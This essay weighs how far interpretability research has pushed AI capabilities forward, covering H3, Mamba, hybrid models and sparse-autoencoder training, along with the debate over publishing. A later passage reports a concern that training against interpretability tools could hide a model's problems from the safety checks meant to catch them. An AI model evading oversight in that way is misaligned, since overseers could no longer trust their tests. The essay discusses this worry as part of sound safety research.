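Here *u*ₜ is the current token, *x*ₜ is the state and *y*ₜ is the output. *A* determines how much of the old state is kept, *B* determines what the new token adds, and *C* and *D* determine what the model outputs. Processing the ten-thousandth token takes no more computation than processing the tenth. But the model can't look up earlier tokens, so it loses any information the state doesn't keep.

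### H3

By 2022, state space models did well on audio but trailed Transformers on language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two artificial tasks to investigate why. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to do such tasks explains most in-context learning. In one task, associative recall, the model receives a string such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a" and has to answer 2, because 2 followed "a" earlier.

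*H3* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2023) reported that small attention models scored 100 on strings of 40 tokens, while two existing kinds of state space model scored 20.1 and 27.1. The same two designs scored 86.0 and 78.0 on the easier 20-token strings in the original paper.

Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models couldn't compare tokens from different parts of a text or reliably remember a token that followed a particular event. The team designed a layer, H3, to do both. It contains a shift component, which remembers the last few tokens, and a storage component, which can hold information for the rest of the text.

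When H3 reads the 2 in "a 2", its shift component still holds "a". The layer multiplies the two signals, which stores the 2 with a link to "a". When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the 2. The shift component does much the same job as the head that records that "sat" came after "cat". H3 scored 99.1 on the longer strings.

The team then trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary text and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

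| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| S4D, an older state space model | 24.9 |
| Gated state spaces, a version for language | 24.0 |
| H3 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 20.6 |
| Gated state spaces with two attention layers | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | 19.6 |

H3 beat gated state spaces by 3.0 points when neither model had attention, but by only 0.2 when each had two attention layers. Attention already provides recall, so a layer built to supply it adds little. This matters for assigning credit because nearly all the large models that later adopted such layers kept some attention.

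The largest H3 model had 2.7 billion parameters and two attention layers. It predicted text better than a Transformer of the same size, with a perplexity of 5.4 compared with 5.7. A 1.3-billion-parameter version generated text up to 2.4 times faster than a similar Transformer. But GPT-3, which OpenAI had released more than two years earlier, was about 65 times larger than the largest H3.

### Hyena and Mamba

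The next project, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023), tried to remove the remaining attention layers. It extended the recall and induction tests and described them as grounded in interpretability research. It also cited Olsson and colleagues as part of the evidence that attention uses only a small fraction of its capacity on language, which suggested that something requiring less computation could replace it. At 335 million parameters, the Hyena model matched a Transformer's perplexity with 20% less training computation.

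In a blog post about Hyena, Poli and colleagues wrote that the project "would not have been possible without" earlier long-sequence models, several ways of building one of Hyena's components, and research on how Transformers work, including the induction heads paper. Taken literally, that statement makes all three essential and gives no way to divide the credit among them.

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) explained that earlier state space models applied the same matrices *A* and *B* to every token, so they couldn't store a name while ignoring the filler around it. Mamba went further by calculating its update from the current token, which lets it store some tokens and ignore others. Gu and Dao based this design on intuitions from two artificial tasks, one about copying selected tokens and one named after induction heads.

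A small Mamba trained on induction sequences of 256 tokens could still solve the task at more than a million. On ordinary text, a Mamba with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size, and Mamba generated text about five times faster than Transformers of similar size. The induction task only requires the model to remember one token for a long time, so the million-token result is less impressive than it sounds. Copying a long document requires remembering all of it, and Mamba's fixed-size state eventually fills up.

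### Chan's change of view

H3 started an argument among safety researchers. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 as the first real example of a danger that had been mostly theoretical. Its author didn't expect H3 or Hyena to bring powerful AI much closer, and thought this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art, but took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously because of the example.

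Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher, was skeptical. He replied in 2023 that other authors had credited interpretability for improvements before, and that as far as he knew "no real capabilities advances" had followed. He thought almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks stops helping as the networks grow, but he acknowledged that a single lasting advance could matter a great deal.

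In March 2024, after reading the Mamba paper, Chan called this line of work the strongest argument that interpretability has concrete capability side effects. He and Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction heads paper, had previously argued that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve frontier models. Chan now found that argument "substantially weaker".

He still didn't think interpretability deserved much of the credit. Researchers had studied how models perform toy tasks long before the induction heads paper, and Gu and Dao hadn't used its measurements. He had mainly changed his mind about whether the new architectures might reach the frontier, which is a separate question from whether they would have existed without Anthropic's work.

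### The hybrids of 2025 and 2026

Developers have since used these ideas in large *hybrid* models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, Nvidia's Nemotron models and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, which combine a few attention layers with many layers that need less compute. Nemotron's lower-compute layers come from the Mamba family, while Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear use forms of linear attention, which also keeps a state of fixed size.

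Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token. Three of every four layers use a method that updates the state *S* as follows:

*S*ₜ = (*I* − *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ) Diag(*α*ₜ) *S*ₜ₋₁ + *β*ₜ*k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

The state works like a small lookup table, in which the key *k* is a label and the value *v* is the information stored under it. *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves the state unchanged. For each new token, the layer first fades old entries at the rates in *α*. It then looks up the value stored under the new key and corrects it towards the new value. *β* sets the size of the correction. Qwen3-Next's version has one fading rate for each head, while Kimi Linear has a separate rate for each row of the table, so it can forget more selectively.

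The hybrid scored 51.0 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 47.2 for a model trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens with attention in every layer. It used up to 75% less memory to store earlier tokens, and generated text up to six times faster at a length of a million tokens. Zhang and colleagues also tried other mixtures. With fifteen of the more efficient layers for each attention layer, the model predicted unfamiliar text worse than one that used attention throughout, so the other layers couldn't fully replace attention.

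Moonshot then built a much larger hybrid, Kimi K3, released in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes it as essentially a scaled-up production version of Kimi Linear. It has 69 linear-attention layers and 24 full-attention layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Another hybrid, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), adopted Kimi's layer after smaller experiments in which that layer scored about 2 to 6 points higher in mathematics than Qwen3-Next's version.

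The 2023 forecast that these architectures wouldn't become the state of the art was partly wrong. K3, a hybrid, was the largest open-weight model in the world, and its update, K3.1 Pro, led the open-weight comparison described earlier. But none of these hybrids is known to be at the frontier. Kimi (2026) acknowledged at launch that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall, and the best open-weight models are still a few months behind the frontier. The public evidence therefore shows that these architectures helped other developers catch up. Frontier developers keep the designs of their leading models secret, so some of those models could also be hybrids.

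### What a hybrid is worth in days

*Kimi Linear* reports a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.16 over full attention in training, which gives a rough estimate of how far hybrids could advance the frontier. If effective compute grows 50-fold a year, that gain equals 14 days of frontier progress. At the slowest growth rate used earlier, it equals 26 days.

The gain may not survive at frontier scale. Moonshot trained five sizes of model and fitted these curves for prediction error *L* and training computation *C*:

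- full attention: *L* = 2.3092 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵³⁶
- hybrid: *L* = 2.2879 × *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵²⁷

The hybrid starts with a lower error but improves slightly more slowly. If both curves continued unchanged, they would meet at around 3 × 10²⁴ operations, far below the largest known training run, and full attention would be better beyond that point. The meeting point is very uncertain, because rounding the exponents differently could move it by a factor of about three. Moonshot tuned the training settings for full attention and reused them for the hybrid, so the hybrid could probably do better.

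Moonshot evidently considered the design good enough to use in a model almost 60 times larger. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 uses training computation about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor. That gain also includes the effects of changes to several other parts of the model and to its data, so it doesn't show how much the linear-attention layers contributed.

The training estimate also leaves out the main advantage of hybrids, which is that they need less compute to process long texts. Companies now train reasoning models by having them generate enormous amounts of text, so a frontier developer could use the saved compute to train for longer. The benefit depends heavily on length. Kimi Linear, a hybrid, processed inputs of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens at about the same speed as the full-attention model and was clearly faster only at around 128,000.

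### How much credit interpretability deserves

Partly because of H3, Chan and another safety researcher, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote a post in 2023 about whether to publish interpretability research. They distinguished three ways that interpretability can advance capabilities. A finding can point directly to a specific improvement, persuade people that a problem is worth working on, or help them test ideas more quickly.

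There is some evidence that research on induction heads contributed insight directly. Kimi Linear's linear-attention layers include a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it. This resembles H3's shift component and the change Olsson and colleagues made to help induction heads form. When Moonshot removed the convolution, training perplexity rose from 9.23 to 9.29. On Kimi Linear's own scaling curve, making up the difference would take about 6% more computation, or five days of frontier progress at the fastest growth rate.

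But interpretability shouldn't get credit for all five days. Convolutions are decades old, and *Kimi Linear* credits the idea to other architecture papers without citing the induction heads paper. It traces linear attention to 2020 and the rule for correcting stored values to 2021, both before Olsson and colleagues published. It does credit Mamba, among others, for letting the current token control what the model forgets. That may be the strongest remaining link to induction heads, but Gu and Dao connect Mamba's mechanism to the gates in much older recurrent networks.

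The induction heads paper is better described as motivating H3. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall test to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others, so it was already six years old. The induction heads paper added a reason to take the test seriously: if recall underlies most in-context learning, a model that fails at recall has a serious problem worth fixing. Without that argument, researchers might have spent longer on other explanations, such as the lack of specialised hardware for state space models.

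Without the work on induction heads, Gu and Dao probably wouldn't have needed years to work out why state space models did badly on language. They had been developing these models since 2020 and already knew about the weakness. Hybrid models didn't depend on the diagnosis, because "Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces" had combined its layer with attention before H3 came out.

For Hyena, faster iteration mattered most. Its designers wrote that they made their breakthrough by scaling the problem down to tests that ran in a few minutes at most. Performance on associative recall correlated somewhat with how well a design predicted real text, so they could reject bad ideas without training a full language model. Moonshot still works this way. It compared its layer with two rivals in tiny two-layer models, using a harder recall test from a 2023 paper whose contributors included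 members of the H3 and Hyena teams. Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, failed every task in that comparison.

The recall test may be the most lasting contribution of this episode, but it is the hardest to credit to safety research, because it is useful to engineers who have never heard of induction heads and the 2016 version would have worked too.

Any estimate of how far the induction heads paper moved the frontier requires a guess about how much later hybrids would have arrived without it. Suppose, generously, that the paper brought them forward by three months, every frontier developer adopted them at once, and the full 1.16-fold gain held at frontier scale. For those three months, the frontier would have been 14 to 26 days ahead of where it would otherwise have been, depending on the growth rate, and most of that lead would have disappeared after that. If hybrids would otherwise have taken longer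 to arrive, the lead would have lasted longer, but it wouldn't have been bigger unless the savings on text generation were worth much more than the savings on training.

### Attention sinks

The discovery of attention sinks led to an improvement much more directly. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when no token is relevant. Many heads then put the weight on the first few tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues named this pattern in 2023, after investigating why models broke down when they discarded the oldest tokens to save memory. Keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent ones fixed the problem. The models could then process streams of millions of tokens, although they still couldn't use the discarded text.

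This is an example of direct insight, because the researchers looked at where the model's attention went, understood why the model failed and changed the part responsible. Developers have since changed the architecture itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in 2025, have an extra learned term that lets an attention head attend to nothing. So at least one frontier developer has used a similar idea, though in models below the frontier.

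*Kimi Linear* uses a gate on each layer's output partly to reduce the same problem. Removing the gate raised training perplexity from 9.23 to 9.25, a difference equivalent to about 2% of training compute, or less than two days of frontier progress. The gate may also help for other reasons.

However, Xiao's team was trying to make language models cheaper to run, and safety had little to do with it. The team's success shows that looking inside a model can help improve it, but also that capabilities researchers will do this themselves when they have a practical problem to solve. Any finding that would help with such a problem is therefore less likely to be delayed for long.

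### Exploratory and targeted research

Commenters on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* disagreed about what safety researchers should do. One argued that a general discovery about Transformers will mostly serve capabilities, because improving capabilities is easier than alignment and attracts more people. This commenter wanted researchers to study something narrower, such as how models represent values, because any use of the results would probably be for alignment.

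Others answered that narrow projects help only with known problems, while exploratory work can reveal new ones. Another commenter feared that barriers to publication would damage a young field and thought it would be good if interpretability drew people away from capabilities research.

One respondent questioned the assumption that easier problems benefit more. If capabilities are easy to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more way may add almost nothing, while a single workable way to make progress on alignment could be hugely valuable if there are very few. H3 fits the claim about capabilities, since its solution to the recall problem improved perplexity by 3.0 points in a model with no attention but by only 0.2 in a model that had another way to recall.

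## Rare findings with large effects

Even on generous assumptions, the induction heads paper advanced the frontier by less than a month. But if a few findings account for most of the total effect, dozens of papers with small effects would not show that the next one will be harmless, because a collection of ordinary papers would probably include none of those findings.

In their 2023 post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan describe research findings as heavy-tailed, which means that rare, extreme cases contribute a large share of the total effect. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the steps of a model's computation.) Most findings lead to no major advance in safety or capabilities, while the paper that introduced the Transformer probably affected the whole field. They warn that someone who has published five minor findings without doing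 harm shouldn't expect a major one to go equally well.

If 45% of all papers did harm, someone who published five would still have a 5% chance of doing no harm, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Five harmless papers are therefore weak evidence that even other minor papers are harmless, and weaker evidence that a major one is.

Their example of a major finding concerns *superposition*. A neural network can represent more concepts than it has separate places to store them because the concepts can overlap, but this overlap makes its internal activity hard to read. Hobbhahn and Chan thought a breakthrough here could greatly improve people's understanding of language models, and could also lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computation Transformers use. They expected developers to gain less from a coding scheme for separating the overlapping concepts than from a fundamental insight into Transformers.

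### If interpretability succeeds

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports interpretability research and guesses that the field isn't yet close to findings that would greatly improve capabilities. He expects this to change if the field succeeds. He argues that researchers will come across serious capability improvements, and will need to work in private, before they understand AI well enough to make a decisive difference to safety. In his contribution to *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, he says he would ideally create a large interpretability community that shares its results only internally and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. He accepts that secrecy slows research.

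Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, goes further in the same post. He thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities because it is still very bad at explaining models. He expects that aligning a powerful system or detecting deception in it will require enough understanding to write a language model as good as GPT-2 by hand, as an ordinary computer program. Developers found today's architectures mostly through poorly informed guesswork, so he doubts they are close to the best that current chips and data allow. Anyone with that much understanding would probably see how to build something far more efficient.

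A handwritten GPT-2 wouldn't itself be dangerous, since training an equally capable model now costs about $73. The danger would come from any general principles its creators had learned, if these also applied to much larger models. But an explanation of how one trained model works needn't include a cheaper way to train the next one, and Bushnaq's argument depends on it doing so.

Hobbhahn and Chan mostly share Bushnaq's expectation. They think interpretability tools will probably help capabilities roughly in proportion to how much they help safety. As evidence against this, they note that most past capability advances came from high-level insights and trial and error, without a detailed understanding of networks. Stephen Casper, another contributor, noted that in most existing examples, making a model more interpretable also made it less capable. Both observations date from 2023, when the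 tools were weaker, so Bushnaq could still be right even if both are true.

### How rare is rare enough

Some invented numbers show when rare findings would dominate. Suppose that effective compute grows 12-fold a year and that a typical safety paper offers a 1% gain, with a 10% chance that the frontier lacks the technique and adopts it. The expected acceleration is about 0.15 days. A tenfold gain that the frontier certainly lacks and adopts is worth about 338 days. If a fraction *q* of papers contain such a gain, the average acceleration per paper, in days, is

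(1 − *q*) × 0.15 + *q* × 338

The two terms are equal when about 1 paper in 2,300 contains a tenfold gain.

| Papers with a tenfold gain | Average acceleration per paper | Share from tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 days | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 hours | 70% |
| 1 in 2,300 | 7 hours | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 hours | 19% |

This comparison favours rare, large gains. If a tenfold gain also had only a 10% chance of being new and adopted, it would have to appear in 1 paper in 230 to outweigh the 1% gains. If instead another team would have found the tenfold technique two months later, the paper could save at most about 60 days, and the threshold would be 1 in 410. Rediscovery after two months wouldn't shorten the 1% gain's head start, which is only a day and a half. With both changes, the threshold is about 1 in 40.

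Nobody has measured how often safety papers contain tenfold gains. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 2,300, someone would have to examine about 6,900 papers and find none. Frontier developers could provide better evidence by saying how many of their training methods came from safety papers and how much each helped, but they have commercial reasons not to.

AI research as a whole gives a rough upper limit on how often a paper contains a tenfold efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms for language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. That allows at most four tenfold gains, because five would multiply to 100,000. The field was producing about 4,000 papers a month by 2023, and its growth rate implies about 130,000 papers in total by then. So at most about 1 paper in 33,000 contained a tenfold gain.

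That is far below 1 in 2,300, but by the same figures, 0.15 days is much too high for an average AI paper. At 0.15 days each, 130,000 papers would have produced 53 years of progress in 11 years. With effective compute growing 12-fold a year, the whole 22,000-fold improvement amounts to about four years of progress, or 16 minutes per paper. Hobbhahn and Chan are probably right that a few findings with large effects produce most of the progress, since two changes account for most of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured. But the 16-minute average already includes such findings, among them the Transformer.

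Most of those papers were unrelated to language models. If only a tenth were related, the average rises to under three hours and the limit on tenfold gains to about 1 in 3,300. Safety papers may also differ from other AI papers. Soares and Bushnaq expect the rate to rise as understanding improves, so a historical average can't refute them. Still, a researcher with no reason to think a paper is exceptional should expect it to have a small effect.

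### Replies to the worry

Hobbhahn and Chan concede that safety benefits are heavy-tailed too, which makes their argument hard to use. A breakthrough on superposition might speed AI up by most of a year, but it might also let people check whether a model is deceiving them. One commenter replying to Conjecture guessed that a month of acceleration does ten times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. If so, a tenfold gain would have to bring more than nine years of safety progress to offset the harm. If the harm and the good are equal, less than one year would be enough. Publishing a large finding can therefore be justified, but only with a case that its safety benefit is very large.

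The writer 1a3orn, quoted in the comments on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, would accept capabilities being six months further ahead if everyone could look inside their models fairly easily five years later. At 12-fold annual growth, six months corresponds to a gain of about 3.5 times, so this trade would justify any gain in the ordinary range but not a tenfold one.

1a3orn argues that tools improve through use, as thousands of people complain about them and fix small faults. Keeping a tool secret gives up those improvements. The loss is smaller when the finding is a single idea that a small group can use without help.

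Neel Nanda gives a different reply in the same post. He takes direct effects seriously and mentions induction heads as an example. But he considers it "too hard and paralysing" to worry about indirect ones, such as attracting people to the field or making a fundamental discovery that others build on. He wants researchers to ask whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without improving anyone's understanding of models. He thinks choosing what to study matters more than deciding whether to publish, and that superposition is worth studying despite the risk.

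The induction heads case supports Nanda's view that indirect effects are hard to foresee, since Olsson and colleagues could hardly have predicted H3 or Mamba. But such effects can still be large. If most of the danger comes from fundamental insights that others build on, a researcher who ignores indirect effects ignores the cases that worry Soares and Bushnaq most. A researcher who asks Nanda's question would catch a training trick but could miss a theory of superposition, because such a theory would improve understanding.

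Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thinks publishing almost all mechanistic interpretability work is straightforwardly good. He ranks the risk far down his list of worries, and suspects that objectors are following a moral rule more than estimating an impact, though he gives no estimate either in his short statement. "Almost all" leaves room for exceptions, so someone who withheld one paper out of 2,300 would still be following his advice. Hobbhahn and Chan likewise recommend publishing low-risk work widely, but they would show work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first, because nobody can take back a published idea.

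Another reply is that most interpretability work is too far from the frontier to matter. One commenter on the post argued that many people are already trying to get more out of training and find it hard, so someone who isn't trying is unlikely to succeed. A second commenter answered that the physicists who studied nuclear fission weren't trying to build weapons. The first commenter advised holding back when there is a specific reason to expect a dangerous use, not because physics in general might lead to a bomb.

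That advice fits the arithmetic, in which a few papers account for most of the expected harm, but it works only if researchers can recognise those papers. A commenter who supported Bushnaq's position doubted that they could, because people often don't learn how an insight can be used until years after it is published. The commenter compared AI to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into one branch for reactors and another for bombs.

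### Interpretability in training since 2025

Work from 2025 and 2026 partly tests Bushnaq's prediction, because interpretability tools have improved and researchers now use them to change models. Some researchers are deliberately seeking capability gains. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) asks whether understanding models better could lead to cheaper inference, better training data and better architectures. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports early successes in using models' internal activity to design reinforcement learning, but says the main challenge is still to turn such insights into better algorithms systematically.

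The largest reported saving comes from Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Resa*. They trained a *sparse autoencoder* on the activity of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, only a few of which are active at a time, and is one way to separate concepts that overlap in superposition. They inserted it into the model, adjusted the model until its predictions were similar with and without the autoencoder, and then removed the autoencoder.

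The model's average score on six reasoning tests rose from 41.2 to 48.1, about the same as the 48.2 of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and answers gave 39.0. The whole procedure cost about $1, and Wang and colleagues estimate that reinforcement learning cost more than 2,000 times as much.

The 2,000-fold saving applies to only one stage of training, although its size makes it sound like the kind of rare finding Hobbhahn and Chan had in mind. If reinforcement learning took half of a frontier developer's training computation and this method eliminated that half, the compute-equivalent gain would be twofold, or 102 days at 12-fold annual growth. There is no evidence that the method works at that scale. The small model had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek's R1, so the method may have drawn out an existing ability.

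It isn't clear that interpretability explains the gain, either. Wang and colleagues counted the "reasoning features" in each layer, meaning features active only at the markers around the model's thinking. They then repeated the procedure on 26 layers. The best result, 49.4, came from a layer with no such features, while the layer with the most scored 47.7. Feature counts and scores did follow a similar overall pattern across groups of layers. But some of the differences between layers may be noise, because two of the six tests have only 30 questions each, and one more correct answer on either raises the average by more than half a point.

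*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Its simplified mathematical model shows how a feature that separates reasoning from other text could merely be tracking a recurring word such as "wait". If that happened here, the method might still work, but its success wouldn't show that anyone understood how the model reasons.

In *Qwen-Scope*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team used sparse autoencoders to try to stop larger models from repeating themselves endlessly. Such repetition happens too rarely in ordinary reinforcement learning for a model to learn much from it. The team found features that become very active during repetition and amplified them to produce one repetitive answer in each group of practice answers, which gave the models a regular supply of examples to learn to avoid.

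Repetition fell sharply, and scores on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages, rose by more than they did with ordinary reinforcement learning:

| Model size | Before | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With induced repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 46.8 | 46.5 | 52.4 |
| 8 billion | 70.1 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 30 billion | 76.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 |

The largest model scored almost five points higher in mathematics than it did with ordinary training, a substantial gain, but the improvement didn't extend to other skills. Averaged over the other five tests, the two methods differed by at most 0.3 points in any of the models. Perhaps the mathematics scores rose because a model stuck in a loop never reaches an answer. *Qwen-Scope* concludes that the method doesn't uniformly improve general capability.

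The team had first tried to amplify features that would make the model produce better answers to learn from, but this wasn't enough to produce correct reasoning over several steps. Bad behaviour was easier to induce. This suggests that the tools can find and remove particular faults but can't yet supply abilities the model lacks, which fits Bushnaq's view that the tools are still weak.

*Features as Rewards* addresses the potentially more important problem of how to reward a model on tasks whose answers are expensive to check by computer. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes on the internal activity of Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter Google model, to judge whether the model had properly corrected or withdrawn a false claim. The probes cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having a stronger model check the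 claims with web search.

The complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those percentage points came from a change in the trained model's ordinary answers, and the rest came from monitoring the model as it wrote and prompting it to correct itself. The measured capability side effect was close to zero. On standard tests, the trained model scored about the same as before, with a two-point drop on the broad exam MMLU and a one-point rise on the science test GPQA.

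Cheap rewards of this kind could still have a large effect later. If probes could reliably judge work in law or research planning, models might improve in those fields as reasoning models did in mathematics. For now, the probes are trained on judgments from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A frontier developer doesn't have a much stronger model to use, so it would need good judgments from people or from slow, expensive checking.

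Other recent work changes how a model behaves more than what it can do. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used interpretability to predict what a model would learn from a set of human preferences. They found that a widely used public dataset made models easier to trick into breaking their safety rules. To test whether they could prevent unwanted lessons, they taught an 8-billion-parameter model traits such as overconfidence, then removed much of the effect by changing the data, the prompts, the reward or the model's internal activity. They can also reverse the method to strengthen a desired trait. They expect the method to extend to training for reasoning, but their experiments concern behaviour and safeguards.

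Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes a more ambitious goal. It compares ordinary training to selective breeding and interpretability-guided training to genetic engineering, and predicts that the guided kind will give a dramatically better return on computation. Goodfire also says it isn't trying to build superintelligence through self-improvement. If the prediction came true at the frontier, the result would be close to what Soares and Bushnaq describe, but so far it is a company's forecast about its own technology.

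The essay's author, Tom McGrath, was more modest in a forum discussion, *themanxloiner's shortform*, which began with the question of whether Goodfire's new $150 million in funding was a big deal. McGrath expected some techniques to bring a "small but bounded capabilities uplift". He thought frontier companies were unlikely customers, because they would want exclusive rights and could easily develop the technology themselves. A critic asked who else would pay for a training method that greatly improved capabilities, and suggested that a frontier company might buy Goodfire.

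That critic was more worried that the technique would spoil a safety test. If developers train a model until its internal activity looks good, they can no longer rely on the tools they used to examine that activity to reveal a hidden problem. McGrath said he would endorse such training in a risky frontier run only with a strong solution to this problem, such as using one set of tools for training and another for testing.

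Interpretability researchers may also start looking harder for large capability gains. Nanda had hoped the field would judge work by how much it teaches people about models, and said he would be sad if status went to making models better. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* proposes judging research partly by what people can do with it, and advises researchers to carry out the action they propose and show its effects. It doesn't require immediate practical results from every project, and the action could be a safety measure. But if more researchers follow this advice, they will test more capability improvements themselves, and how often past papers produced large gains will become a less reliable guide to how often future papers will.
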